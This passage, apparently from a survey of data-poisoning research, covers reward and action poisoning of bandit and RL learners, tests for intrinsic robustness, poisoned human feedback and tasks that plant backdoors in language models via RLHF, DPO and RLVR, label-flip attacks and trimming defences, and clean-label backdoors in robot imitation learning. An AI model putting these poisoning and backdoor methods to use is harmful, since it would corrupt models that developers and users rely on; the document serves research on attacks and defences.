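| U2, Rakhsha and colleagues | That the learners have low regret | Close to an informed attacker's, after a long first phase | Proofs for finite MDPs |
| VA2C-P, Sun and colleagues | The learning algorithm | A limited number of batches, and heavy computation | Simulations |
| Action evasion and inducing, Xu and colleagues | The possible states and actions | Few steps, large changes | Bounds for efficient learners, simulations |
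| Targeted penalty, Xu and Singh | The possible states and actions, and a target policy | Average changes of 0.1 to 1.8 times the reward range | Bounds for efficient learners, simulations |
| Partner's behaviour, Mohammadi and colleagues | The environment, or the victim's rewards and a place to practise | Departures from the partner's usual policy | Proofs for finite MDPs, small simulations |

Xu and colleagues compared action evasion with the black-box version of VA2C-P on a simulated swimmer trained with PPO. The swimmer's average reward per episode over all of training was 30.1 without an attack, 25.5 under VA2C-P and 14.8 under action evasion, which also ran about 50 times faster. But under the settings used, VA2C-P could not choose which batches to poison, so the comparison did not test the main idea behind it.

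Knowledge of the task still helped the attacker. When the attacker penalised the actions of a moderately good policy instead of a random one, the swimmer's average reward fell to 7.1, and with an expert policy it fell to −2.2. This requires the attacker to have a good policy for the task before the victim starts training.

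## 2022 to 2026: which problems cannot be poisoned cheaply

Most defences against poisoning change the learner, but some problems are hard to poison even when the learner has no defence, because the attacker cannot change the rewards enough to make the target policy look best. Researchers call these problems *intrinsically robust*.

In this work, an attack is cheap if it makes the learner pick the target in all but a vanishing share of rounds while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. A problem can therefore count as robust fairly easily. An attack that has to change one reward in every hundred for as long as training lasts is not cheap by this definition, but an attacker might still be willing to carry it out.

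### Articles that share features

In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang found that some linear bandit problems are robust to poisoning. In a linear bandit, the learner estimates a weight for each feature and uses the same weights to predict every arm's reward. Suppose a site has an article about politics, one about sport and one that is half of each. If the weights are 0.6 for politics and 0.2 for sport, 40% of readers click on the mixed article.

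An attacker cannot make the mixed article score higher than both the politics and sport articles. Whatever weights the learner estimates, the mixed article's predicted reward is the average of the other two. LinUCB adds a bonus for uncertainty, but the mixed article's bonus is never larger than the average of the other two bonuses. Suppose the attacker deletes every click on the politics article, so that the learner estimates a weight of 0 for politics. The mixed article still gets clicks from 40% of its readers, so the learner estimates a weight of 0.8 for sport and shows the sport article. Deleting the clicks on sport as well still wouldn't put the mixed article ahead of both.

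The sport article is easier to promote because its features are not an average of the others'. The attacker deletes all clicks on politics and three quarters of those on the mixed article, which lowers their click rates to 0 and 0.1. Both rates are consistent with a politics weight of 0, and sport now has the highest rate, at its unaltered 0.2.

A target at a corner can still be out of reach, because the attacker can't keep changing the target's own rewards without exceeding its budget. In an example from Wang, Xu and Wang, three arms have the features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and the first is the target. The true weights are (1, 1), so the arms earn 1, 3 and 1. To leave the target's reward at 1, the attacker has to keep the second weight at 1. If the first weight is w, the other two arms earn 2 + w and 2 − w, so at least one of them earns 2 or more. Weights of (0, −1) would make the target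 best, but only if the attacker changed its reward in nearly every round. Without the third arm, the attack is easy, because weights of (−2, 1) leave the target at 1 and lower the second arm to 0.

The general test is to find false weights of limited size that keep the target's reward unchanged and put it ahead of every other arm by the largest possible margin. Wang, Xu and Wang proved that an attack can succeed with little poisoning if and only if this margin is positive. In an ordinary bandit, each arm has its own feature, so the attacker can lower one rival without affecting the predictions for any other arm. This is why the earlier attacks on ordinary bandits worked for every target.

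*Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* found a similar geometric condition in 2020 for attacks that alter a visitor's features when the learner keeps separate weights for each arm. Such an attack is possible only if some plausible set of weights for a target arm lies outside the region spanned by the other arms' plausible weights.

An attacker who doesn't know the true weights can still attack in two stages. In the first, which lasts about √T rounds, the attacker falsifies all the rewards so that the target looks best. The learner then picks the target often, which lets the attacker estimate its true reward. In the second stage, the attacker uses that estimate to run the test and, if the margin is positive, changes only the other arms' rewards. The total change grows like T^(3/4) against LinUCB and like T^(4/5) against robust phased elimination. Wang, Xu and Wang acknowledge that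 the false rewards follow a different pattern in each stage, so a learner that checks for sudden changes could detect the attack.

### Lists, networks and routes

In *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits*, Balasubramanian, Li and colleagues (2023) studied learners that choose several things at once, such as the headlines in a list or the roads in a route, and see a separate result for each. An attacker could treat every combination as an arm and use an ordinary bandit attack, but there are about 75 million ways to choose five headlines from 100. The cost would grow with that number and could easily exceed T. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore count an attack as cheap only if it also starts working after a number of rounds that grows at most polynomially with the number of parts.

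Their attack gives the lowest possible reward to every part that doesn't belong to the target combination, and leaves the target's parts alone. Whether it works depends on this gap:

(true reward of the target) − (highest reward of any other combination after the attack)

If the gap is positive, the attack succeeds with little tampering against any no-regret learner whose regret grows polynomially with the number of parts. If it is negative, some learner resists every attack that uses little tampering. The theorem does not cover a gap of exactly zero, where the outcome depends on how the learner breaks ties.

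The gap can be negative when choosing routes. Suppose every road has a delay between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants drivers to take a route of five roads with an average delay of 0.5 each, or 2.5 in total. A direct route uses two other roads. Even if the attacker reports the maximum delay on both, the direct route's total is 2, so it is still faster.

The gap is never negative when the learner is looking for a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points without loops. All spanning trees on the same points have the same number of links, so any alternative to the target replaces at least one of the target's links with one that now has the maximum weight. Balasubramanian and colleagues proved the same for ranked lists in which a reader clicks on the first attractive item, if the attacker doesn't care about the order of the items.

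The route experiments used a network of 1,892 nodes built from Flickr data. With randomly picked targets, the total amount of poisoning grew more and more slowly, and the learner kept choosing the target. With targets picked to have a negative gap, the amount grew in proportion to time, and the learner hardly ever chose the target.

Some combinatorial problems can be attacked with little tampering only by someone who already knows them. Balasubramanian and colleagues constructed a problem in which any of many pairs of items would satisfy the attacker, but only one pair can be promoted with little tampering. An attacker who knows which pair that is lowers the rewards of everything else, while one who doesn't has to make the learner try the pairs in turn. To make one pair look best, the attacker lowers the rewards of items from the other pairs, then has to raise them again to test the next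 pair. The learner keeps collecting records of those items in the meantime, so each switch takes several times as long as the one before. If each switch takes ten times as long, the tenth takes a billion times as long as the first.

The proof concerns CUCB, the combinatorial version of UCB. For networks and ranked lists, the attacker's lack of knowledge matters much less, because the gap is never negative and the attacker can use the same attack without calculating the gap.

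### When rewards have a lowest value

Limits on the rewards can also protect an agent that moves between states. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two states, where the agent can stay in its current state or move to the other. Staying earns 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, and moving earns 1 from either. Each episode lasts two steps, and the attacker wants the agent always to stay.

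Recorded rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker changes them only when the agent departs from the target policy, since any other attack would require too much tampering. An agent that starts in the first room and stays there, as the target policy prescribes, earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead moves to the second room and stays there, the attacker can cut the reward for moving to 0 but cannot change the 0.6 for staying, because staying follows the target policy. The target policy therefore always earns at least 0.1 less than moving first and then staying.

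Replacing the agent's actions without changing the rewards also fails. If the attacker turns every move into a stay, an agent that tries to move earns 0.5, which only ties with the target policy of always staying. That policy is the worst possible from the first room, so replacing actions fails here as it does in a bandit whose target is the worst arm.

An attacker who combines the two methods can force any policy. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and records a reward of 0. In the example, an agent that tries to move gets 0, remains in the first room and then earns 0.25 for staying, so its total is 0.25, compared with 0.5 under the target policy. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the environment, but must make more changes if some target action earns very little.

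If the learner's regret grows like √T, the number of actions the attacker replaces and the total change to the rewards also grow like √T. No attack can work on all such learners with totals that grow more slowly than √T, because the wide elimination algorithm of Chen and colleagues withstands them.

If rewards have no lower bound, an attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone. In the two-room example, recording a reward below −0.1 for moving makes staying the better choice. Rangi and colleagues extended this to an attacker who knows only a range for the average rewards. The attacker assumes that the target action leads to the worst possible future and any other action to the best, then makes the false reward for the other actions low enough to outweigh the difference. The attacker doesn't need to learn the transitions, and the total change still grows like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.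 Unlike U2, the attack works on a single learner.

Swapping actions can still work. In *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2021) showed that an attacker who doesn't know the environment can use swaps alone to make a learner called UCB-H follow a policy of the attacker's choice very often. The number of swaps grows only logarithmically.

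### A test for linear MDPs

In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues extended the test for linear bandits to linear MDPs with episodes of H steps. The feature vector φ(s, a) describes taking action a in state s, and the reward at step h is φ(s, a) · θₕ, where θₕ is a vector of d weights. The attacker knows the environment and looks for false weights θ†ₕ that give the target policy π† the largest possible margin ε:

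| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| The target action beats every other action by at least ε in each state that the target policy visits | Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε |
| The target action keeps its true reward in those states | φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ |
| The false weights are no larger than the model allows | ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d |

Q† is the Q-value calculated from the false weights and the true transitions, assuming the agent follows the target policy afterwards. It is linear in the false weights, so the problem is convex, and standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions. By the theorem, a cheap attack exists if and only if the best margin, ε*, is positive.

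If ε* is positive, the attacker uses the false weights to set the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy. By the second condition, the attacker doesn't need to change the reward while the agent follows that policy. The number of departures is at most the agent's regret divided by ε*, so against any no-regret learner, the fraction of steps on which the attacker must change the reward goes to zero.

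To prove the other direction, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues needed only one no-regret learner that resists cheap attacks. They chose LSVI-UCB, which estimates Q-values from features and adds a bonus for uncertainty, much as LinUCB does for single rewards. If a cheap attack on it succeeded, the learner would follow the target policy in nearly every episode and receive mostly genuine rewards, so its estimates for the target actions would be accurate. It would keep choosing those actions only if it rated no alternative higher. One could then use its estimates to construct false weights that meet all three conditions with a margin of at least zero. If ε* is negative, no such weights exist, so the attack can't have succeeded.

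The argument is weaker when ε* is exactly zero, because it rules out only attacks of the kind that the three conditions describe.

A negative margin doesn't guarantee that other learners resist poisoning. Even LSVI-UCB needed a modification that pulls its estimated weights towards zero more strongly as training goes on. This raises the proven bound on its regret from the usual order of √T to T^(3/4). For a million episodes, that is an increase from 1,000 to about 32,000, ignoring constants.

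The test also requires the target action to be the best choice in every state that the target policy visits, so an attacker who would accept it in most states might succeed where the test predicts failure. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues partly allow for this by letting the attacker list several acceptable actions for each state, as long as the resulting policies all visit the same states. Otherwise the attacker has to test each policy separately. A developer who wanted to show that a problem is safe from every target would have to do the same, which is impractical with more than a few states.

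Several earlier results are special cases. With one step per episode, the test becomes the one for linear bandits. In the two-room example, ε* is −0.1 if the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, matching the 0.1 by which the target policy trails. If each state and action has its own feature and the attacker can change each reward by at most Δ, the margin is positive whenever Δ exceeds Δ₃, the threshold that Zhang and colleagues found for Q-learning. The paper presents its formula for the margin in that case as exact, but the formula can only be a lower limit, because attacks can succeed well below Δ₃, as in the news site example.

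For an attacker who doesn't know the environment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues designed a two-stage attack similar to the one on linear bandits, again with a total cost of order T^(3/4). The guarantee depends on many assumptions, including that the learner's first stage provides enough clean records of the target policy. If the attacker's calculations fail to find a positive margin, this attack has no guarantee, but a different one might still work.

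### How well the test predicts attacks

Few realistic tasks are linear MDPs, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. Training is partly random, so each run gives different features, and the test classified some versions of the same task as attackable and others as robust. The researchers collected 100 versions of each kind for every task and attacked each version for up to 20,000 episodes.

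They judged the attacks by whether the total change to the rewards levelled off, compared with a straight line fitted to the start of training, and by whether the agent ended up behaving as the attacker wanted. The table shows how often each result matched the prediction.

| Task | What the attacker wanted | Predicted attackable: cost levelled off | Predicted attackable: agent obeyed | Predicted robust: cost did not level off | Predicted robust: agent did not obey |
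|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Run backwards | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar (driving up a hill) | Climb the opposite hill | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum (balancing upright) | Hold it at 90 degrees | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

On these tasks, 97% to 100% of the predicted successes did succeed by either measure, and 88% to 95% of the predicted failures failed. On FrozenLake, a small grid world, 93% to 100% of the predictions were right.

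Predictions that an attack will fail are harder to confirm, because another attack might succeed where one fails. In 7% to 12% of the versions predicted to be robust, the agent adopted the attacker's behaviour anyway. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the features describe each task only approximately. The percentages come from the attack based on the test itself, though the experiments also included Xu and Singh's black-box attack for comparison.

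The results also don't show that a task such as HalfCheetah is robust. The same robot appears in both groups, and the researchers stopped CTRL early and adjusted its settings by hand to get enough versions of each kind. A prediction applies to one set of learned features and doesn't guarantee anything about the original task.

Errors in those features can change the prediction. In a separate experiment, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated artificial linear MDPs with 20 states and added noise before running the test. With the most noise in the reward weights, the test was still correct in at least 98% of cases where the true margin was more than 0.1 away from zero, but in only 60% of the closer cases. Noise in the transitions never changed the result, but even small amounts of noise in the features often did. In most realistic tasks, the developer has to estimate the features.

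## 2023 to 2026: poisoned feedback in the training of language models

A developer who trains a language model usually has to estimate the rewards too, because no formula measures how helpful an answer is. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The prompt serves as the state and the whole answer as the action, so the problem resembles a contextual bandit. Developers often get these comparisons from outside contractors, users or public datasets, and anyone who contributes comparisons can influence what the model learns.

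### Three ways to learn from feedback

The original method first trains a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score r. It assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A to B is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually PPO, then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. A penalty with weight β keeps the model close to the reference model it started from.

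Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. It uses the same formula, but replaces an answer's score with

β × log(probability of the answer now / its probability under the reference model)

With β = 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as likely scores about 0.23. The developer can then train the language model directly on the comparisons.

Neither method is needed when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding. The model writes several answers to each task, the program scores them, and the training algorithm, often GRPO, makes the answers with above-average scores more likely.

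| Method | Data from outside | What an attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | Pairs of answers, with labels saying which is better | Labels, or whole pairs |
| DPO | The same | Labels, or whole pairs |
| Automatically checked answers | Tasks and their solutions | Tasks |

An attacker who adds whole preference pairs doesn't need false labels. *DPOison-VL* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. Its attacker alters the images in ways people can't see but marks the better answer in each pair as preferred, so someone who checked every label would find no errors.

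### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tampered with human feedback to plant a backdoor through the reward model. A language model trained on this feedback would behave harmfully when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, flipped selected labels to make a model write longer answers, and the model remained about as safe as before. Flipping labels at random lengthened the answers less and made the model more harmful, so that attack would have been easier to notice.

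*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) compared 22 models under two types of attack. Larger models were not always more resistant. The effect of an attack had a log-linear relationship with the poisoned share of the data, meaning that a plot of the two is a straight line when one axis is logarithmic. Triggers that were not in the poisoned data also activated some backdoors.

Planting a backdoor seems to take less poisoned data with DPO than with PPO. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, planted backdoors in DPO-trained models by poisoning 0.5% of the data, and reported that PPO-based methods require at least 4%.

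Such thresholds also depend on earlier training. Before learning from preferences, a model usually learns to imitate example answers, and an attacker may poison those too. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned both stages. The table shows the attack success rate for a small model, Qwen3 1.7B, after DPO.

| Poisoned share of the examples that teach refusal | Poisoned share of the DPO pairs | Attack success rate |
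|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples gave a success rate above 90% before preference training, but clean DPO reduced it to almost nothing. The backdoor was apparently dormant rather than gone, since a few poisoned pairs brought it back. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons achieved almost nothing on its own. It worked on the larger models when the earlier examples were poisoned as well, though the 1.7B model resisted even then. A developer who tested each stage separately would therefore underestimate the risk. (Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages to compare attacks with equal budgets, but they are shares of different datasets, so equal totals needn't mean equal numbers of false records.)

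A model can also learn a false preference without acting on it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the DPO pairs. After training, two models preferred the attacker's answer in 98.7% and 99.6% of those poisoned pairs, up from 6.5% and 1.3%. On new prompts, the attack succeeded only 30% and 7% of the time.

One possible reason is that DPO raises the probability of one answer relative to another, which doesn't necessarily make that answer likely. Suppose the attacker's answer starts with a probability of one in a billion and the other answer with one in a million, and training swaps these probabilities. The attacker's answer is now a thousand times as likely as the other, but the model will still almost never write either.

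### How many pairs to add

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) calculated how many false preference pairs an attacker must add to make the learner adopt a target policy. They assume that rewards are linear in the features of the answers, and that the attacker knows the environment and can find a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

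Starting from an empty dataset, the attacker needs very few pairs. The learner minimises its prediction error plus a penalty of λ/2 × ‖ω‖², where ω holds the reward weights, and the penalty pulls the weights towards zero. Suppose the attacker wants the weights ω† and adds identical pairs that each give the preferred answer a lead of x under those weights. The pairs hold the weights in place if

(number of pairs) × x/(1 + e^x) = λ‖ω†‖²

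Each pair has little effect if the lead x is small, or if it is so large that the learner already predicts the label almost perfectly and has little to correct. The best x is about 1.28, where the fraction is 0.278. With λ = 1 and weights of length 1, the attacker needs 1/0.278 ≈ 3.6 pairs, which rounds up to four.

Clean data raises the number. For the reward-model method with one prompt and one answer at a time, the paper's upper limit is

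(λ‖ω†‖² + 2n‖ω†‖)/0.278

where n is the number of clean pairs. With 10,000 of them, this is about 72,000, or seven false pairs for every clean one. The true requirement may be far lower, and it is zero if the clean data already leads to the target policy.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, cite this work as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs proportional to the clean dataset. What the proofs establish is that a proportional number is enough. The only lower limit with clean data present is for DPO, and it *falls* as the dataset grows:

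(λ/0.278) × (distance between the target's and the reference model's parameters)² − n

This formula leaves out a small tolerance and some rounding. With λ = 1 and a distance of 10, the first term is about 360. The attacker therefore needs at least 260 false pairs if there are 100 clean ones, but the formula gives no positive minimum once there are 360 clean pairs.

Nika and colleagues conclude from these limits that DPO becomes harder to poison, relative to the reward-model method, as the target moves away from the reference model. The experiments in which DPO needed less poison seem to contradict this, but the comparison relies on the same lower limit, so for a dataset of thousands of pairs it holds only if the target is very far from the reference model. The experiments also planted backdoors, whereas the theory covers changes to the whole policy.

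### Each flipped label is a fixed push

An attacker who can only flip labels is limited to the pairs already in the dataset. Yang and colleagues found that the attacker's problem has a simple structure for DPO with *log-linear* policies, in which the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Training follows the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest, downhill until the gradient is zero. Let Δψ be the preferred answer's features minus the other answer's. If the model currently gives the recorded label a probability of p, that pair contributes −β(1 − p)Δψ to the gradient. After a flip, it contributes +βpΔψ. The difference is

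βpΔψ + β(1 − p)Δψ = βΔψ

The probability p cancels out. At p = 0.8, for example, the pair's pull changes from 0.2β in one direction to 0.8β in the other. At p = 0.5, it changes from 0.5β in one direction to 0.5β in the other. Both changes have size β, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training starts.

Let g be the gradient of the clean error at the target policy. Training will settle on the target if the pushes from the flipped labels add up to exactly −g, so the attacker has to find pairs whose fixed pushes have that sum. Suppose three pairs offer the pushes (0.2, 0), (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.2). If −g is (0.3, 0.1), flipping the first two labels works. If −g is (0.3, 0), no subset works, so the attacker can't reach the target exactly. Deciding whether a suitable subset exists is NP-hard in general.

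A lower limit on the number of flips follows directly. Each answer's feature vector has length at most 1, so Δψ has length at most 2 and one flip pushes by at most 2β. Even if all the pushes point the same way, cancelling g requires

number of flips ≥ ‖g‖/(2β)

In the small example, g has length 0.316 and 2β is 0.2, so one flip can't be enough. For a larger dataset with ‖g‖ = 40 and the same β, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. If the attacker can accept a remaining gradient of length 4, the minimum is 180.

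The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, but g usually grows with it because the error is a sum over all pairs. Doubling a dataset of 10,000 pairs by adding similar ones would raise ‖g‖ from 40 to about 80 and the minimum from 200 flips to 400, which is 2% of the pairs in both cases. The same argument applies when the attacker adds pairs instead of flipping them, since the gradient of one pair is also shorter than 2β. So for log-linear DPO, an attacker who opposes what the clean data teaches does need a number of false pairs that grows in proportion to the amount of clean data.

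A backdoor can escape this rule if its trigger has a feature that never occurs in the clean data, because the clean pairs then contribute nothing to the gradient in that feature's direction, however many there are. Rare triggers give attackers the same advantage against game-playing agents. In a real language model, the trigger is less completely separated from the clean data, because what the model learns about refusing harmful requests carries over to prompts that contain the trigger.

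(A smaller β makes each flip weaker, but it isn't necessarily a defence, because it also makes the clean pairs weaker.)

Yang and colleagues also give a stricter test that takes the directions of the pushes into account. No attack with K flips can succeed exactly if

‖g‖² > B² × [K + μK(K − 1)]

B is the length of the longest push, and μ, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the two most similar pushes line up. With ‖g‖ = 40, B = 0.2 and μ = 0.1, the attacker needs at least 628 flips instead of 200. But a large dataset is likely to contain two nearly identical comparisons, which brings μ close to 1 and the minimum back to about 200. The test covers only one target at a time, and failing it doesn't prove that an attack exists.

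The paper offers a slow, thorough search for a subset of labels to flip and a greedy search that picks the flip best aligned with the target at each step. To test them, the researchers chose seven labels to flip among 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset and derived the target from those flips. Both searches found the seven labels, and the greedy search took about a seventh of a millisecond. The retrained policy was 0.012 away from the target and 0.224 away from the clean policy. The test therefore shows that the search works when an attack exists, but not how often one exists for a target that an attacker would want.

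Real language models aren't log-linear. Flipping a label still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes as the model learns, so the attacker can no longer calculate it once and reuse it.

### Are automatically checked answers safer?

Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust" to preference poisoning. They reason that training uses no external preference labels that an attacker could flip, since the model generates its own answers and a fixed rule scores them.

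Two months earlier, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, had reported a backdoor in models trained this way. Adding about 200 poisoned tasks to the training set was enough to create it, without changing the program that marks the answers. The models complied with harmful requests much more often when the trigger was present, and otherwise behaved much like models trained on clean tasks.

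These findings are compatible, because preference labels and tasks are different entry points. Sanderson and colleagues are right that an attacker can't flip labels that don't exist. But the developer still has to get the tasks from somewhere, and a task determines which answers earn a reward. The game opponent that lost on purpose to plant a backdoor also did not alter the reward calculation. If several parties generate the answers during training, one of them can submit poisoned answers. Sanderson and colleagues mention this as another entry point but exclude it by assuming a trusted central computer.

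Guo and colleagues say the number of poisoned tasks needed does not depend on the dataset's size. The full training sets had 8,000 to 13,000 tasks, so the 200 poisoned tasks made up 1.5% to 2.5% of each set, and the effect stayed similar when the researchers varied the amount of clean data. This is consistent with the idea that clean data does little to counter a rare trigger, but it is weak evidence about training sets with millions of tasks. The trigger is also long, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge makes it easier to detect. A developer who uses checked answers avoids false labels but still needs to know who wrote the tasks.

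### Learning from corrupted comparisons

Work on defences began with datasets in which an attacker may have altered a share ε of the comparisons in any way, including the answers themselves. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) describes the single-agent results, which Mandal and co-authors first published in 2024. One method leaves an error of order ε^(1/4), and a better one reduces this to order √ε. The policy gradient methods that tolerate corrupted episodes have errors of the same two orders.

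Nika, Mandal and colleagues extended this to several agents with separate preferences. Their learner first estimates the rewards by maximum likelihood, leaving out the comparisons that fit worst, and then allows for the remaining error when it calculates Q-values. If the data covers every direction in the feature space, the error is almost proportional to ε, which is close to the best possible. If the data covers only a good joint policy and any one agent's departures from it, the error is of order √ε. In both cases the error grows with the number of agents. The first two algorithms are too slow to be practical, so the researchers added a faster one that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium and keeps the √ε rate.

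*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) studies a learner that collects feedback as it learns. A strong adversary sees each true label and may flip up to C labels in total. The learner can't ask about the same experience twice to check for a flip. It sets each label's weight before the label exists, so a flip can't increase its own influence. Like many of the robust bandit algorithms, the learner's algorithm needs to know an upper limit on C.

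Earlier defences for DPO mostly assumed random labelling mistakes. In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who had also published the label-flip attack, published a defence against deliberate flips in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. The size of a flip's effect on training, β‖Δψ‖, is the same whichever way the label currently points, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. If there are at most K flips, the developer discards the K pairs whose flips would have the largest effect and trains on the rest.

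Let S be the sum of those K pushes, δ the largest push that remains and N the number of pairs. The error is an average over pairs here, not a sum. The gradient then differs from that of clean DPO by at most

(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K)

The first term limits the bias from discarding pairs that may have been genuine, and the second limits the effect of flips among the remaining pairs. If N = 10,000, K = 500, δ = 0.1 and the discarded pushes average 0.18, the terms are 0.014 and 0.005, which total 0.019.

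Without any defence, 500 flips could shift the gradient by at most S/N = 0.009. The guarantee with trimming is always weaker than this, because its formula includes S/N. Trimming helps only if the discarded pairs would have affected the model in roughly the same way as the others. The actual bias is then much smaller than the first term, and the attacker's largest possible effect falls from 0.009 to 0.005.

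The experiments trained small log-linear policies on 160,000 comparisons, with 30% of the labels flipped. Yang and colleagues measured how far each policy was from one trained on clean data, with 0 meaning no difference. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest pushes, trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. This is the best case for trimming, because it discards exactly the pairs that the attacker flipped. Giving those pairs less weight instead of discarding them reduced the distance to 0.064.

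The benefit was much smaller against their own targeted attack. DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the reference model had a distance of 0.130, and adding trimming reduced it to 0.118.

The guarantee fails if the developer sets K below the true number of flips. Setting K too high discards more genuine comparisons. In tests with fewer flipped labels, the defence could do more damage than the attack.

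## Up to 2026: poisoned demonstrations in imitation learning and robotics

Robots often learn from recordings of a person or another program performing a task, without any rewards. Behaviour cloning fits a policy to the recorded actions, as an image classifier learns labels for pictures, so an attacker can poison it by changing those actions, and there is no reward to counteract the changes. On the news site, a reward of +1 for gossip did not make a reinforcement learner show gossip to tagged readers, because stories led to more clicks later. Behaviour cloning ignores later clicks, so if the log has 100 tagged readers and the attacker changes the editor's choice to gossip for 90 of them, the cloned policy will show gossip to about 90% of such readers. *Divide and Repair* (2023) describes earlier work in which a demonstrator chose movements that taught simulated robots to lose their balance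 instead of walking or kicking a ball.

A classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect the next, but a robot's mistake can lead to a state that no demonstration covers, where the robot is likely to make more mistakes. If a policy goes wrong with probability 0.1% per step and never recovers, it spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. A classifier with the same error rate averages 0.1 mistakes on 100 pictures and 0.2 on 200.

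Because errors compound, an attacker who only wants the robot to fail may need to cause just one wrong action at a bad moment. Compounding errors make it harder to get the robot to perform a different task, since the attacker has to keep it on course until that task is finished.

### Correct actions, marked images

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with a clean-label attack, which leaves the demonstrated actions unchanged. The policies learned to drive a simulated racing car from images, choosing between gas, brake, left, right and doing nothing. The attacker added a red 3 × 3 pixel patch to 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator pressed the gas, or 2.31% of all frames.

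The demonstrator pressed the gas in about 46% of all frames, but in every frame with a patch. The patch predicts the action perfectly and is easier to recognise than a bend in the road, so the network learns to press the gas when the patch appears.

| Patch | Average score without the trigger | Gas chosen when the trigger was present |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean training) | 841 | 30.8% |
| Red | 839 | 96.5% |
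| Fixed pattern of random noise | 837 | 80.4% |

The score stayed about the same until the attacker had patched 70% to 80% of the gas frames, and it collapsed at 100%, when the policy had no examples of pressing the gas without a patch.

A clean-label attack can only trigger an action that the demonstrator also takes, and pressing the gas on a straight road does little harm. The attacker therefore waits for moments when the policy is almost certain that it should do something else. Kalra and colleagues measure this certainty by the entropy of the policy's action probabilities:

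H = −[sum over all actions of π(a | s) × log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and H is 0 when one action has probability 1. The attacker shows the patch when H is below 0.005 and the policy's chosen action is not gas. If only two actions are plausible, an H below 0.005 means that one of them has a probability above 99.9%. In a sharp left bend, for example, steering left may be the only sensible action, and accelerating sends the car off the track.

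With a budget of 100 triggered frames, showing the red patch at random moments reduced the average score from 833 to 795, while choosing the moments by entropy reduced it to −4,732. The scores varied greatly between runs, so a few very low scores may account for much of that average. With the noise patch, the score fell from 858 to 577.

This attacker needs to read the policy's action probabilities and insert the patch into the camera image while the car is driving. The experiments used only one simulated game and tested no defences.

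### Robots that follow written instructions

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the blue cup on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually train a published model further on demonstrations from their own robot. An attacker can tamper with the published model or the demonstrations.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared attacks on three VLA models in *AttackVLA*. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of ten tasks, and poisoned 4% of the demonstrations for every backdoor. BadVLA, an earlier attack that only has to make the robot fail, had average success rates of 98% to 100%. But robots often fail without an attack. One of the backdoored models completed only 19% of the longest tasks when no trigger was present, so an attack that did nothing would have an 81% success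 rate on those tasks.

An attacker who only wants the robot to fail can poison just part of a demonstration. In *SilentDrift* (2026), the attacker changes only the critical phases of a movement, and the training curves look the same as those of a clean model.

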